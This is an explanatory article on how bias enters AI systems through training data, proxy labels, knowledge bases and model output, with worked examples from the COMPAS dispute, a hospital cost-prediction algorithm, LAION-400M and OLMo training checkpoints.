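# How bias enters AI systems from training data, human-written knowledge and the output of other models

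## What bias is and how it passes into AI systems

Bias in artificial intelligence (AI) is a systematic difference in how a system represents or treats groups of people. A lending model is biased if it rejects a larger share of reliable borrowers in one group than in another, and so is a chatbot that nearly always portrays nurses as women. Bias enters AI systems through the data developers train them on, the facts and rules that people write for them, and the text or decisions that other AI systems produce.

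The technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027, quoted in *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024), defines bias as a "systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". This definition includes differences that are not faults, such as a spam filter treating spam differently from other email. People who call a difference between groups of people a bias are usually objecting to it, so they need to give a reason. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on bias in language software and found that many never explained which behaviour was harmful, to whom, or why.

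### Statistical and social bias

In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is wrong on average, so that the errors would not cancel out even if the survey were repeated many times. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to training data, defining statistical bias as a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it currently is. Sampling can cause this mismatch. A court that wants to predict which defendants will commit a crime while awaiting trial can learn only from those whom judges released, because the records don't show what the others would have done. Measurement can also cause it. Records of crime are largely records of arrests, and if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the data will make that group look more criminal than it is. Arrests here are a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in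 training in place of what the model is meant to predict.

Data can have social bias even if it contains no errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that measuring crime perfectly would remove the statistical bias but not the social bias, because crime rates also reflect social injustice and the way a society defines crime. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) uses housing to illustrate the distinction. Redlining, the practice by which American lenders refused mortgages in Black neighbourhoods, changed where people live, so even an accurate register of addresses reflects its effects. If the register misses more households in some districts than in others, it also has a statistical bias.

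Better sampling and measurement can repair a statistical bias, but they cannot settle what a search engine should show for "CEO" when women run 5 percent of Fortune 500 companies, as they did in 2018. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) uses this example. Google changed its image results to show more women, which required a judgement about what the results are for that could not be derived from the data.

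Researchers also sort bias by the harm it does. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly. Representational harm arises when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harm matters in its own right, although it often gets attention only because it may lead to allocational harm, for example if a language model that has learned a stereotype is later used to screen résumés. They add that people who appeal to these later effects rarely measure them. About a fifth of the papers in their survey gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) adds a category that is easier to test, capability fairness, which means that a language model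 performs a task equally well for different groups unless there is a good reason for the difference.

### How a model learns, and where bias gets in

Most current AI systems learn from examples, whereas older programs followed instructions that people wrote by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a model consists of layers of simple connected units, and whenever it makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, to improve its performance. A language model's basic training exercise is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text that somebody has already written. Perplexity measures how badly a model does at this, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

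Training happens in stages, which *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data along with the models. The first and by far the largest stage, pretraining, uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, scientific papers and similar sources. A shorter "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens strengthens mathematics, code and question answering. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses. Preference tuning follows, using pairs of responses in which one counts as better. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for good answers, often on tasks where a program can check the result. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and comparing them shows at which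 stage a behaviour appeared.

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining but can still greatly change how a model portrays people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for Olmo 3 at 45 billion tokens, under 1 percent of the pretraining total. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had Olmo 3 checkpoints write about workers of unstated gender. The odds that the worker was a woman rose with every post-training stage, to about three times the pretrained model's. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7 percent in the fine-tuning data, which is too little to explain the shift, so word counts in a dataset do not reliably predict what a model will do after training on it.

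Many systems also use documents after training. In retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, software searches a collection for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to answer. Gaps in the collection carry over to the answers, even when the training data were balanced.

Bias from the first source, the dataset, enters mainly during pretraining, which uses so much text that nobody could read more than a small fraction of it. In systems that make predictions about people, bias also enters through the labels the model learns to predict.

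Human-written knowledge can enter an AI system at almost any stage. Some of it takes the form of rules, such as a medical formula that adjusts a test result for the patient's race. Much of it is held in knowledge bases, which are stores of facts that people write or edit for machines, often as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (nurse, works in, hospital). Developers train models on these stores, retrieve facts from them, or build them directly into software. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (2022), a survey of bias in such stores, notes that the bias may come from the attitudes of the surrounding society or from design choices about how to formalise a fact. If someone enters a stereotype as common sense, the software processes it in the same way as any other fact.

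Developers deliberately add the output of other models during midtraining and post-training. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, include synthetic (model-generated) examples and "thinking traces", the step-by-step working that a reasoning model produces before its answer. Model-written text also reaches later pretraining sets by accident, since people post it on the web. A system's outputs, including its decisions, can also change the data that it or its successor later learns from, which creates a feedback loop. Repeated training on model output can lead to model collapse, in which models first lose rare content and later decline in quality.

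### Reproducing a skew and amplifying it

Bias amplification is a stronger skew in a model's output than in its training data, and it can happen without any change in what the model has learned. For example, a model might be trained on data in which 70 percent of nurses are women, and learn exactly that proportion. A user then asks for 1,000 stories about a nurse, without hinting at gender. If the software draws each nurse's gender at random from the learned distribution, about 700 of the nurses will be women, which reproduces the skew in the data. If it always picks the most likely gender, all 1,000 will be women.

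Always choosing the most likely answer gives the highest accuracy. If 70 percent of nurses are women, guessing "woman" for every nurse is right 70 percent of the time. Guessing "woman" for a random 70 percent of them and "man" for the other 30 percent is right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A classifier optimized only for accuracy will therefore choose the majority label when it has no better clue, as *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) explains.

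A setting called temperature usually places text generators somewhere between the two policies. At temperature 1, the software samples from the learned distribution unchanged. At a temperature T below 1, it raises the odds to the power 1/T, so at 0.5 the odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, and the share of women rises from 70 to about 84 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the share approaches 100 percent. This holds for models that write from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in the blanks of a page over several passes, and the order in which they fill them can also distort the result. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes one that gave a 66 percent probability to a story's manager being a woman, but whose default procedure wrote a woman in 21 percent of the stories.

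Zhao and colleagues measure amplification by comparing the share of women among people doing an activity in the training images with the same share in the model's predictions on new images of the same kind. For cooking, the share rose from 66 percent in the training images to 84 percent in the predictions. In controlled experiments, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues found that amplification varied with the model's accuracy, capacity and overconfidence and with the amount of training data (*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, 2022). It appeared mainly where a person's group was easier to recognise than the thing the model had to classify. Preference tuning may add to amplification, since human raters tend to favour the kind of text that the pretrained model already finds likely, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). The same paper found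 that supervised fine-tuning can either increase or reduce the variety of a model's output.

Something close to the 100 percent case occurs in practice. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked four commercial models for profiles of workers in 41 occupations. For two of the models, every profile in the typical occupation had the same gender. In 16 percent of the combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender in the profiles was the opposite of the real one. All four models made most chefs women, for example, though women hold only 23 percent of chef jobs in the US. The study compares the profiles with the labour market, but measuring amplification in the strict sense requires comparing them with the training data, which the makers of most commercial models do not publish.

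### Measures of fairness, and why they conflict

Equal opportunity is a common yardstick for systems that make decisions about people. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) define it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, using the example of a loan. People who would repay the loan should have the same chance of getting it, whichever group they belong to. The equal opportunity gap is the difference between the groups' chances. If 100 applicants in each of two groups would repay, and the lender approves 90 of them in the first group and 70 in the second, the gap is 20 percentage points. Comparing overall approval rates would be simpler, but a lender could pass that test by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other.

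Measuring the gap assumes that the recorded outcome is correct. Where that outcome is a poor proxy, a model can have a gap of zero and still give wrong results for the people the record misrepresents.

Another measure is calibration. A risk score is calibrated within groups if it matches the actual rate of true cases in each group. For example, about 80 percent of the people with a score of 80 percent should turn out to be true cases, whichever group they belong to. In general, no score can satisfy both calibration and equal error rates, though both sound like minimum requirements. To illustrate, an invented tool predicts re-arrest and gives everyone a score of either 80 percent (high) or 20 percent (low).

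| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Re-arrested in the end | 50 | 32 |
| High score: re-arrested / not | 40 / 10 | 16 / 4 |
| Low score: re-arrested / not | 10 / 40 | 16 / 64 |
| False alarms among those not re-arrested | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Misses among those re-arrested | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups. Yet a person in group A who stays out of trouble is more than three times as likely to get a high score as such a person in group B. The cause is the difference in base rates, the share of true cases in each group (50 and 32 percent). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, puts the connection in one equation:

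FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, FPR the false alarm rate, FNR the miss rate, and PPV the share of high scorers who are true cases. If two groups have the same PPV but different p, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version that covers scores of any kind and conditions that hold only approximately. The two exceptions they found are perfect prediction and equal base rates. Their theorem applies to a human judge as well as to software.

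This was central to the best-known dispute over a biased algorithm. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the maker, replied that a high score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were correct about the numbers. In the Florida data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were recorded as reoffending, so a score that meant the same for both groups had to produce some imbalance of this kind.

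Researchers still disagree about which measure to give up. The philosophical paper *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false alarm rates as a measure of fairness. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) points out that enforcing equal errors makes a positive prediction carry more information about one group than about the other. The theorem also assumes that the recorded base rates are accurate. If police arrest one group more readily, part of the difference between 51 and 39 percent may be measurement error, and a score calibrated to arrests is then not calibrated to actual offending.

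### Three kinds of trust

Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards agency NIST, that bias can do harm whatever the developers intended and makes public trust in AI harder to earn. People may trust a system to be accurate for everyone, and a medical tool that works less well for one group of patients breaks that trust even if nobody is refused anything. They may also trust a system to treat groups alike, which an accurate system can fail to do. The scores in the table are accurate in the sense of calibration, but their mistakes still fall unequally across groups.

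They may also rely on someone being able to find the faults. The usual method is an audit, a structured test of a dataset or system for differences between groups. What an audit can find depends on what the developer releases. Outsiders can compare Olmo 3's checkpoints and search its training data. An auditor of a closed commercial model can show that nearly all the nurses in its output are women, but has little way to tell whether the skew came from the pretraining text, post-training or the temperature setting.

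## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial tool that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. They had the tool's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records. They also knew what the developer had trained it to predict, which auditors of commercial algorithms rarely know. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The developer had trained the tool to predict how much patients would cost, and hospitals used the predictions as a measure of how much care patients needed.

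### The programme and its score

The extra care comes from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, more primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals try to give them to the patients who would benefit most, and assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The algorithm in this case was Impact Pro, sold by a division of UnitedHealth Group, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

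The tool uses a year of insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its inputs include the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. For other patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

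Cost was a conventional choice of label. A model can only learn to predict something that is in the data, and *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations, points out that health records have no variable called "future health needs". Insurance claims record costs, and sicker people generally cost more. Hospitals also had reason to care about cost, since some of their contracts with insurers made them bear part of the risk of high spending. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

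But spending reflects the care people receive, which can be less than they need. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, and that doctors' prejudices and patients' distrust of the health system also play a part. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors. Patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care if the doctor was Black.

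Black patients in the sample cost more on average than white patients, $8,442 against $7,540 a year, because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses against 1.2. The shortfall in spending on Black patients appears only when they are compared with white patients who are equally ill.

### Comparing patients with the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. If R is the score and H is a patient's health in the year that the score is supposed to predict, an unbiased score satisfies

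E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

Black and white patients with the same score should be equally healthy on average. To test this, the researchers grouped patients by score percentile and calculated the average health of each racial group within each percentile. The measure of health has to be independent of the label, because otherwise the test only checks whether the model learned to predict the label. The researchers used the number of active chronic conditions in the patients' medical records.

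At the 97th percentile, where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic conditions than white patients (4.8 versus 3.8). Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had worse diabetes, kidney function and anaemia, along with higher blood pressure and cholesterol. The researchers estimated from earlier medical studies that the difference in blood sugar alone corresponded to a 30 percent difference in the risk of death.

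The researchers ran a simulation to express the gap in terms of places on the programme. They took a white patient above the threshold and a Black patient below it, swapped the two if the Black patient was sicker, and repeated this until the next pair were equally ill. The swaps raised Black patients' share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents the second figure as the effect of changing the label from cost to illness, but the models that the researchers retrained produced a much lower share. The simulation never moved a sick white patient up from below the threshold. It also used illnesses that doctors recorded later, which a real model would have had to predict.

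The score did much better at predicting cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was therefore well calibrated for cost in both groups, and a developer who tested it only on cost would have approved it. This accuracy made the bias unavoidable, because if Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, then Black patients who cost the same must be sicker. A Black patient had to be in worse health than a white patient to get the same help, which damages trust that a system treats groups alike.

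Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues argue that the choice of target matters more than the choice of inputs, and that no automated check can detect a wrong target. They contrast this problem with the one in pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood from light passing through the skin. The devices measure the right quantity but do so less accurately in Black patients, so comparing accuracy between groups can reveal the fault. To find the fault in a proxy label, someone first has to specify what the score should predict and then find a way to measure it.

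Software can help to compare candidate labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a method called AEquity to the same case. A sample of 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of the available data, with equal numbers of each race, was enough to identify which of three labels (total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions) produced the least bias. The method still depended on people having thought of an alternative to cost.

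### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their label. One predicted total cost, another predicted "avoidable" cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients that each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

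| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients among those selected, but the selected patients accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs instead of 16.5 percent. The model trained on illness did almost as well on avoidable costs as the one trained on total cost.

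Doctors had the final say over most enrolments, but they corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking at random among people with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, while picking those with the most predicted illness within each band of scores would have made it 26.9 percent.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's developer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. This cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. They were still working on a version for general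 use when the study was published.

### Is cost ever the right target?

UnitedHealth said in response to the study that the cost model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true, and predicting cost would be enough for some purposes. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that some developers want to identify expensive patients to reduce total spending. An insurer drawing up a budget also needs to know what patients will cost, whatever the reasons.

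The hospital's mistake was to use predicted cost to decide who needed help. Even a hospital that only wanted to save money might have done better with another label. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programmes save money by preventing medical crises, while increasing spending on things like primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost is therefore closer to what a programme can reduce. The model trained on avoidable cost identified more of it than the total-cost model did, and selected about 50% more Black patients. This seems a stronger argument against using total cost than an appeal to fairness, because it applies even to a payer interested only in savings. However, none of the labels tests the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most, which would require estimating how much the programme changes each patient's health.

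Measured illness also depends on access to care. A chronic condition gets into the records only if the patient sees a doctor who diagnoses it. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) trained a model to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes, and compared its scores with the actual presence of the disease. The model underestimated the risk for every group, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues accept that measures of health have this problem, and add that even a blood pressure reading exists only for people who come in for care. They recommend checking a score against several measures of health, arguing that all the ones they used are much less biased than cost. If Black patients are more often undiagnosed, the true gap in the hospital study was larger than 26.3 percent, and a model retrained on diagnoses would close only part of it.

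Missing diagnoses also make it harder to interpret the main contrary result. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) examined two cost-predicting models sold by their employer, the consultancy Milliman, using data from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. They compared 135,247 Black people with the same number of white people of similar ages. In the top 3 percent of scores from one model, Black people had 21.5 chronic conditions on average and white people 21.7, so the gap had disappeared. But the counts came from insurance claims, the same kind of record the model uses to predict cost, and there were no laboratory results to check them against. Rode and Leida acknowledge that their test misses illnesses that nobody recorded.

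Rode and Leida think their models did well partly because they do not use a patient's past costs. There is independent evidence for this explanation. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that extra information can make a model worse when its label is a proxy. Suppose that two patients have the same diagnoses, but one had higher medical bills last year. That patient will probably have higher bills next year too, perhaps because of easier access to doctors, without being any sicker. Past spending then improves the prediction of cost and distorts the prediction of illness. In the simplest case, where the prediction changes in a straight line with the extra input Z, leaving Z out is guaranteed to reduce the average squared error on the true outcome if

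E[Cov(need, Z | X)] and E[Cov(cost, Z | X)] have opposite signs

Here X stands for the other inputs, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The result also holds if the covariance with need is zero.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, one with all 150 inputs and one with 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details such as race. They used an artificial dataset that the hospital study's team had released to imitate its confidential records. However many patients the programme enrolled, the model with fewer inputs found more who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more of the patients it selected were Black. So a developer who has no better label than cost can still reduce the harm by choosing the inputs carefully.

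### Proxy labels in later research and rules

The hospital study has become a standard example of "label bias", the error that occurs when a model learns from a proxy that misrepresents some groups. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates targets that nobody can observe, such as all the crimes behind a set of arrest records, from targets people could measure but usually don't. Health needs are the second kind, since a hospital could pay to assess its patients in detail. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) discusses label bias as part of a proposal for "data bias profiles", which would describe a dataset's faults and support the European Union's AI Act.

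Language models can pick up similar proxies from their inputs, even when they aren't trained on a cost label. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested how models judge the urgency of emergency patients' conditions. The models treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of a more serious condition. Ambulance use differs between racial groups even among similarly ill patients, so a model may rate a white patient as more urgent than a non-white patient with identical symptoms. Changing a training label would not fix this, because the distortion comes from a detail in the patient's description.

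In 2019 the cost algorithm did not break any regulator's rule, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. New York's health and financial regulators still wrote to UnitedHealth that October, telling it to show that the tool did not discriminate or to stop using it. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes, and a rule under it has since included a section on "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). Organisations that use AI or other decision tools for care must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*.

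A federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed the following June that the other provisions, which include the section on decision tools, remained in force. The duty falls on the organisations that use the tools, and their staff may not know what the tools were trained to predict. In a worked example by Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, a health system's team describes its software only as a "risk engine", and an auditor has to read the developer's promotional materials to learn that it predicts cost.

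## LAION-400M and OLMo: tracing bias from open training data to models

Two projects with public training data let researchers compare a model's bias with the data it learned from. LAION-400M is a collection of about 400 million captioned web images used to train models that connect pictures with words. OLMo is the family of language models that includes Olmo 3. In both cases, the models' stereotypes follow how often things appear together in the data. Researchers agree less about how much of this pattern later training removes.

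### Counting the people in LAION-400M

The captions in LAION-400M are mostly alt text, the short descriptions that website owners attach to images, and they often leave out the gender or race of the people shown. Earlier auditors therefore searched the captions for hateful language, inferred gender from pronouns, or labelled only the pictures for certain occupations. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled people across the whole dataset. LAION distributes links instead of images, and some links had stopped working, but the researchers' copy still held 90.7 percent of the original image-caption pairs.

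Detection software drew 277 million boxes around people. The researchers discarded every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. A human annotator checked 200 images and found no mistakes in 82.5 percent of them. Another 10 percent had a box around something that was not a person, and in 7.5 percent the software had missed someone.

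Three AI models sorted 3 million boxes by gender into female, male, mixed and unclear. The researchers kept 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which the three models had agreed on, and used them to train a smaller classifier that could process the whole dataset. They labelled race and ethnicity in a similar way, after searching the captions for words, such as country names, linked to seven categories. The labels describe how people look to an observer, which may differ from how they identify.

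Two people then independently labelled 648 of the images. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On race and ethnicity, the classifier's average kappa with the two people was 0.638, while their kappa with each other was 0.654. The classifier was therefore about as reliable as a second human, but perceived race is itself a fairly unreliable measurement. On gender, the classifier never confused men with women, though it sometimes guessed from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

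Men appear in 42 percent of the boxes and women in 35 percent. White people appear in about 28 percent, roughly four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes show no clear sign of race or ethnicity.

Girrbach and colleagues then collected the images whose captions contain any of 63 crime-related words. Earlier tests had shown that CLIP, a widely used model for matching images with text, sometimes puts photographs of men into crime-related categories. For each group, they calculated

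Δ = (share of people beside crime words) / (share of people in the whole dataset) − 1

Men's share of the people beside crime words was 57 percent higher than their share of the dataset. The share was 51 percent higher for Black people, 206 percent higher for Middle Eastern people, and 13 to 20 percent higher for Latino, Southeast Asian and South Asian people. It was 22 percent lower for both white and East Asian people. An increase of 206 percent about triples a group's share, so a group that made up 2 percent of the dataset would make up about 6 percent of the people beside crime words.

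These figures don't show how many of the pictures portray anyone as a criminal. A caption containing the word "murder" may belong to a photograph of a victim, a detective or an actor. But a model trained on these pairs learns only from the picture and caption, so it may associate the word with the people shown, whatever their role. If a photo search or moderation tool inherits that association, it damages people's trust that the tool treats groups alike. Collecting more data does not necessarily help. In an earlier audit, Birhane and co-workers found that training on a larger LAION dataset can amplify such stereotypes, including the labelling of Black and Latino men as criminals.

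### From captions to CLIP and Stable Diffusion

CLIP turns every image and every piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers, and training pushes the vectors of an image and its own caption closer together. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. To find out whether CLIP associates a word c more with women or with men, Girrbach and colleagues compared the word with pictures of each:

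d(c) = (mean similarity to pictures of women − mean similarity to pictures of men) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the similarities across all the pictures, a measure of how widely they vary. If "nurse" had an average similarity of 0.24 to pictures of women and 0.21 to pictures of men, and s was 0.02, the association score would be 1.5. A positive score means that CLIP associates the word more with women than with men.

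The researchers then looked up the same words in LAION-400M. For each word, they took the captions containing it whose images showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They did this for more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", leaving out any that appeared fewer than 100 times. Finally, they fitted a straight line that predicts a word's association score from its share of women in the data, and measured the fit with

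R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the line) / (sum of squared distances from the average score)

R² is 1 if every word lies exactly on the line, and 0 if the line does no better than predicting the average score for every word. For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, R² was 0.71 when the test pictures also came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with pictures from two other collections. The pattern was similar across 12 CLIP models.

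Stable Diffusion generates images from a text prompt, so its gender bias is easier to observe. The researchers used two early versions to generate 742,000 images covering every category and counted how many showed women. R² was 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other. Both versions learned from parts of LAION-5B, a larger successor to LAION-400M, and the researchers assumed that the two datasets pair words and people in similar ways.

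They summarise the results by saying that direct co-occurrence predicts 60 to 70 percent of the models' gender bias. This figure is an R², which measures how well differences between words in the data predict differences between words in the model, so balancing the captions would not necessarily remove 60 to 70 percent of the bias. If a model doubled every skew in its data, all the words would still lie on a straight line and R² would be 1. R² can therefore be high even when a model strongly amplifies bias, or associates every word more with men than the data do.

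A good fit also does not prove that the captions caused the bias, because the same stereotypes can affect the data in several ways at once. For example, captions about nurses may share words such as "caring" with other captions whose pictures mostly show women. CLIP could learn from those other captions to associate nurses with women, even if the pictures of nurses were balanced. Girrbach and colleagues did not measure such indirect links. They also used one AI model both to help label the people in LAION-400M and to label the people in Stable Diffusion's images. A mistake made in both places would strengthen the correlation, although the human check suggests that men and women were rarely confused.

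The researchers did not test for causation, which would require retraining CLIP on data with different proportions of men and women. A causal link is still plausible, because CLIP is trained to match these pictures with these captions. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three percentage points, so most of the remaining variation has some other source.

The regression results for race were inconclusive because too few images paired the words with people who were not white. The +206 percent figure therefore describes the dataset, and the study does not establish how much of that association CLIP or Stable Diffusion picked up.

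### When a language model learns stereotypes

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) did a similar count for text in *How Far Can Bias Go?*. They looked for gendered words near the names of 220 occupations in Dolma, the pretraining text of the first OLMo model with 7 billion parameters. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. For an average occupation, the more common gender made up 75 percent of the gendered words in Dolma and 85 percent in texts that the pretrained model generated. This suggests amplification in the strict sense, though part of the gap may come from the counting, because the researchers discarded generated texts that mentioned both genders.

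Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, used OLMo's checkpoints to find out when such patterns appear. They tested more than 780 checkpoints from several model families, mainly with two sentence collections, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Each item pairs a stereotyped sentence with one that contradicts the stereotype, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The bias score is the percentage of items for which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more likely, after adjusting for length. A score of 50 percent is supposed to mean no overall preference.

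The table follows OLMo 2 1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, through its training. The last column shows its perplexity when predicting the final words of story passages.

| Stage | CrowS-Pairs, all items | Gender items | Religion items | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.1% | 56.9% | 20.7% | Extremely high |
| 0.5% of pretraining | 54.9% | 59.7% | 34.2% | 13.6 |
| 6.8% of pretraining | 58.1% | 63.4% | 43.2% | 6.6 |
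| End of pretraining | 59.7% | 64.7% | 43.2% | 4.8 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 59.1% | 64.7% | 41.4% | 5.6 |
| After preference tuning | 59.9% | 65.9% | 43.2% | 6.2 |
| Final model | 59.7% | 65.6% | 44.1% | 6.2 |

Yahia and colleagues conclude that the model acquired its bias in about the first 7 percent of pretraining. Nearly two-thirds of the rise in its bias score came in the first 0.5 percent. The model kept getting better at predicting text long after the bias score levelled off. The researchers suggest that stereotypes are common word patterns, which a model learns the same way it learns the rest of the language.

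To test this explanation, they checked whether the model preferred stereotypes that were common in its training text. Raw counts would mislead, because a common word appears near almost everything. The researchers instead used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which adjusts for how common each word is:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ N(u, v) × M / (N(u) × N(v)) ]

M is the number of words in the text, N(u) and N(v) are the number of times u and v each appear, and N(u, v) is the number of times u appears within 40 words of v. The researchers also add 1 to each count, which makes little difference unless the words are rare.

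One of their test items says that Italy is full of "lazy" people in one version and "diligent" people in the other. Suppose that a text of 1 billion words contains "Italy" 100,000 times, "lazy" 20,000 times and "diligent" 5,000 times. "Italy" has "lazy" nearby 320 times and "diligent" nearby 40 times. The two PMI values are then

- Italy and lazy: log₂ [320 × 1,000,000,000 / (100,000 × 20,000)] = log₂ 160 ≈ 7.3
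- Italy and diligent: log₂ [40 × 1,000,000,000 / (100,000 × 5,000)] = log₂ 80 ≈ 6.3

The difference is 1, which on this scale means a factor of two. After adjusting for how common each word is, "lazy" appears near "Italy" twice as often as "diligent" does, while the raw counts suggest eight times as often.

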